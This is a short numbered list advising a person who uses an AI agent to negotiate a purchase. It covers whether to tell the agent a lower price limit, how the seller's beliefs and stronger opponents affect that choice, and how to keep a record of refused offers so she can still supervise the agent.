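1. She should identify whose knowledge could cause harm. If she fears that her agent will give away her limit, she can tell it a lower one. Whether it should know the seller's limit is a separate question, which she can test by running the same practice negotiation many times with and without that fact.
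2. She should ask who will know what her agent knows. If the seller will assume that it knows her real limit, giving it a lower one may only lose her the sale. Protected hardware of the kind used to prove deletion could show the seller which limit the agent received. Even a proven limit can clash with one that the seller has already fixed, as in a commitment race.
3. She should repeat the test against stronger opponents, including other companies' models and a seller that knows her limit and asks for nearly all of it. Suppose keeping her agent ignorant of a fact gains her 0.18 of the surplus against a weak seller and loses her 0.36 against a strong one. Ignorance is then worthwhile only if fewer than a third of sellers are strong.
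4. She should work out what she will no longer be able to supervise. An agent that believes her limit is $500 will report that it was right to refuse an offer of $700, although she would have accepted. She needs a record of the offers it refused, so that she can correct the limit next time. If the seller knows that she reads this record while an offer is still open, it has a reason to hold out for more, so she should read it only after the offer has expired.
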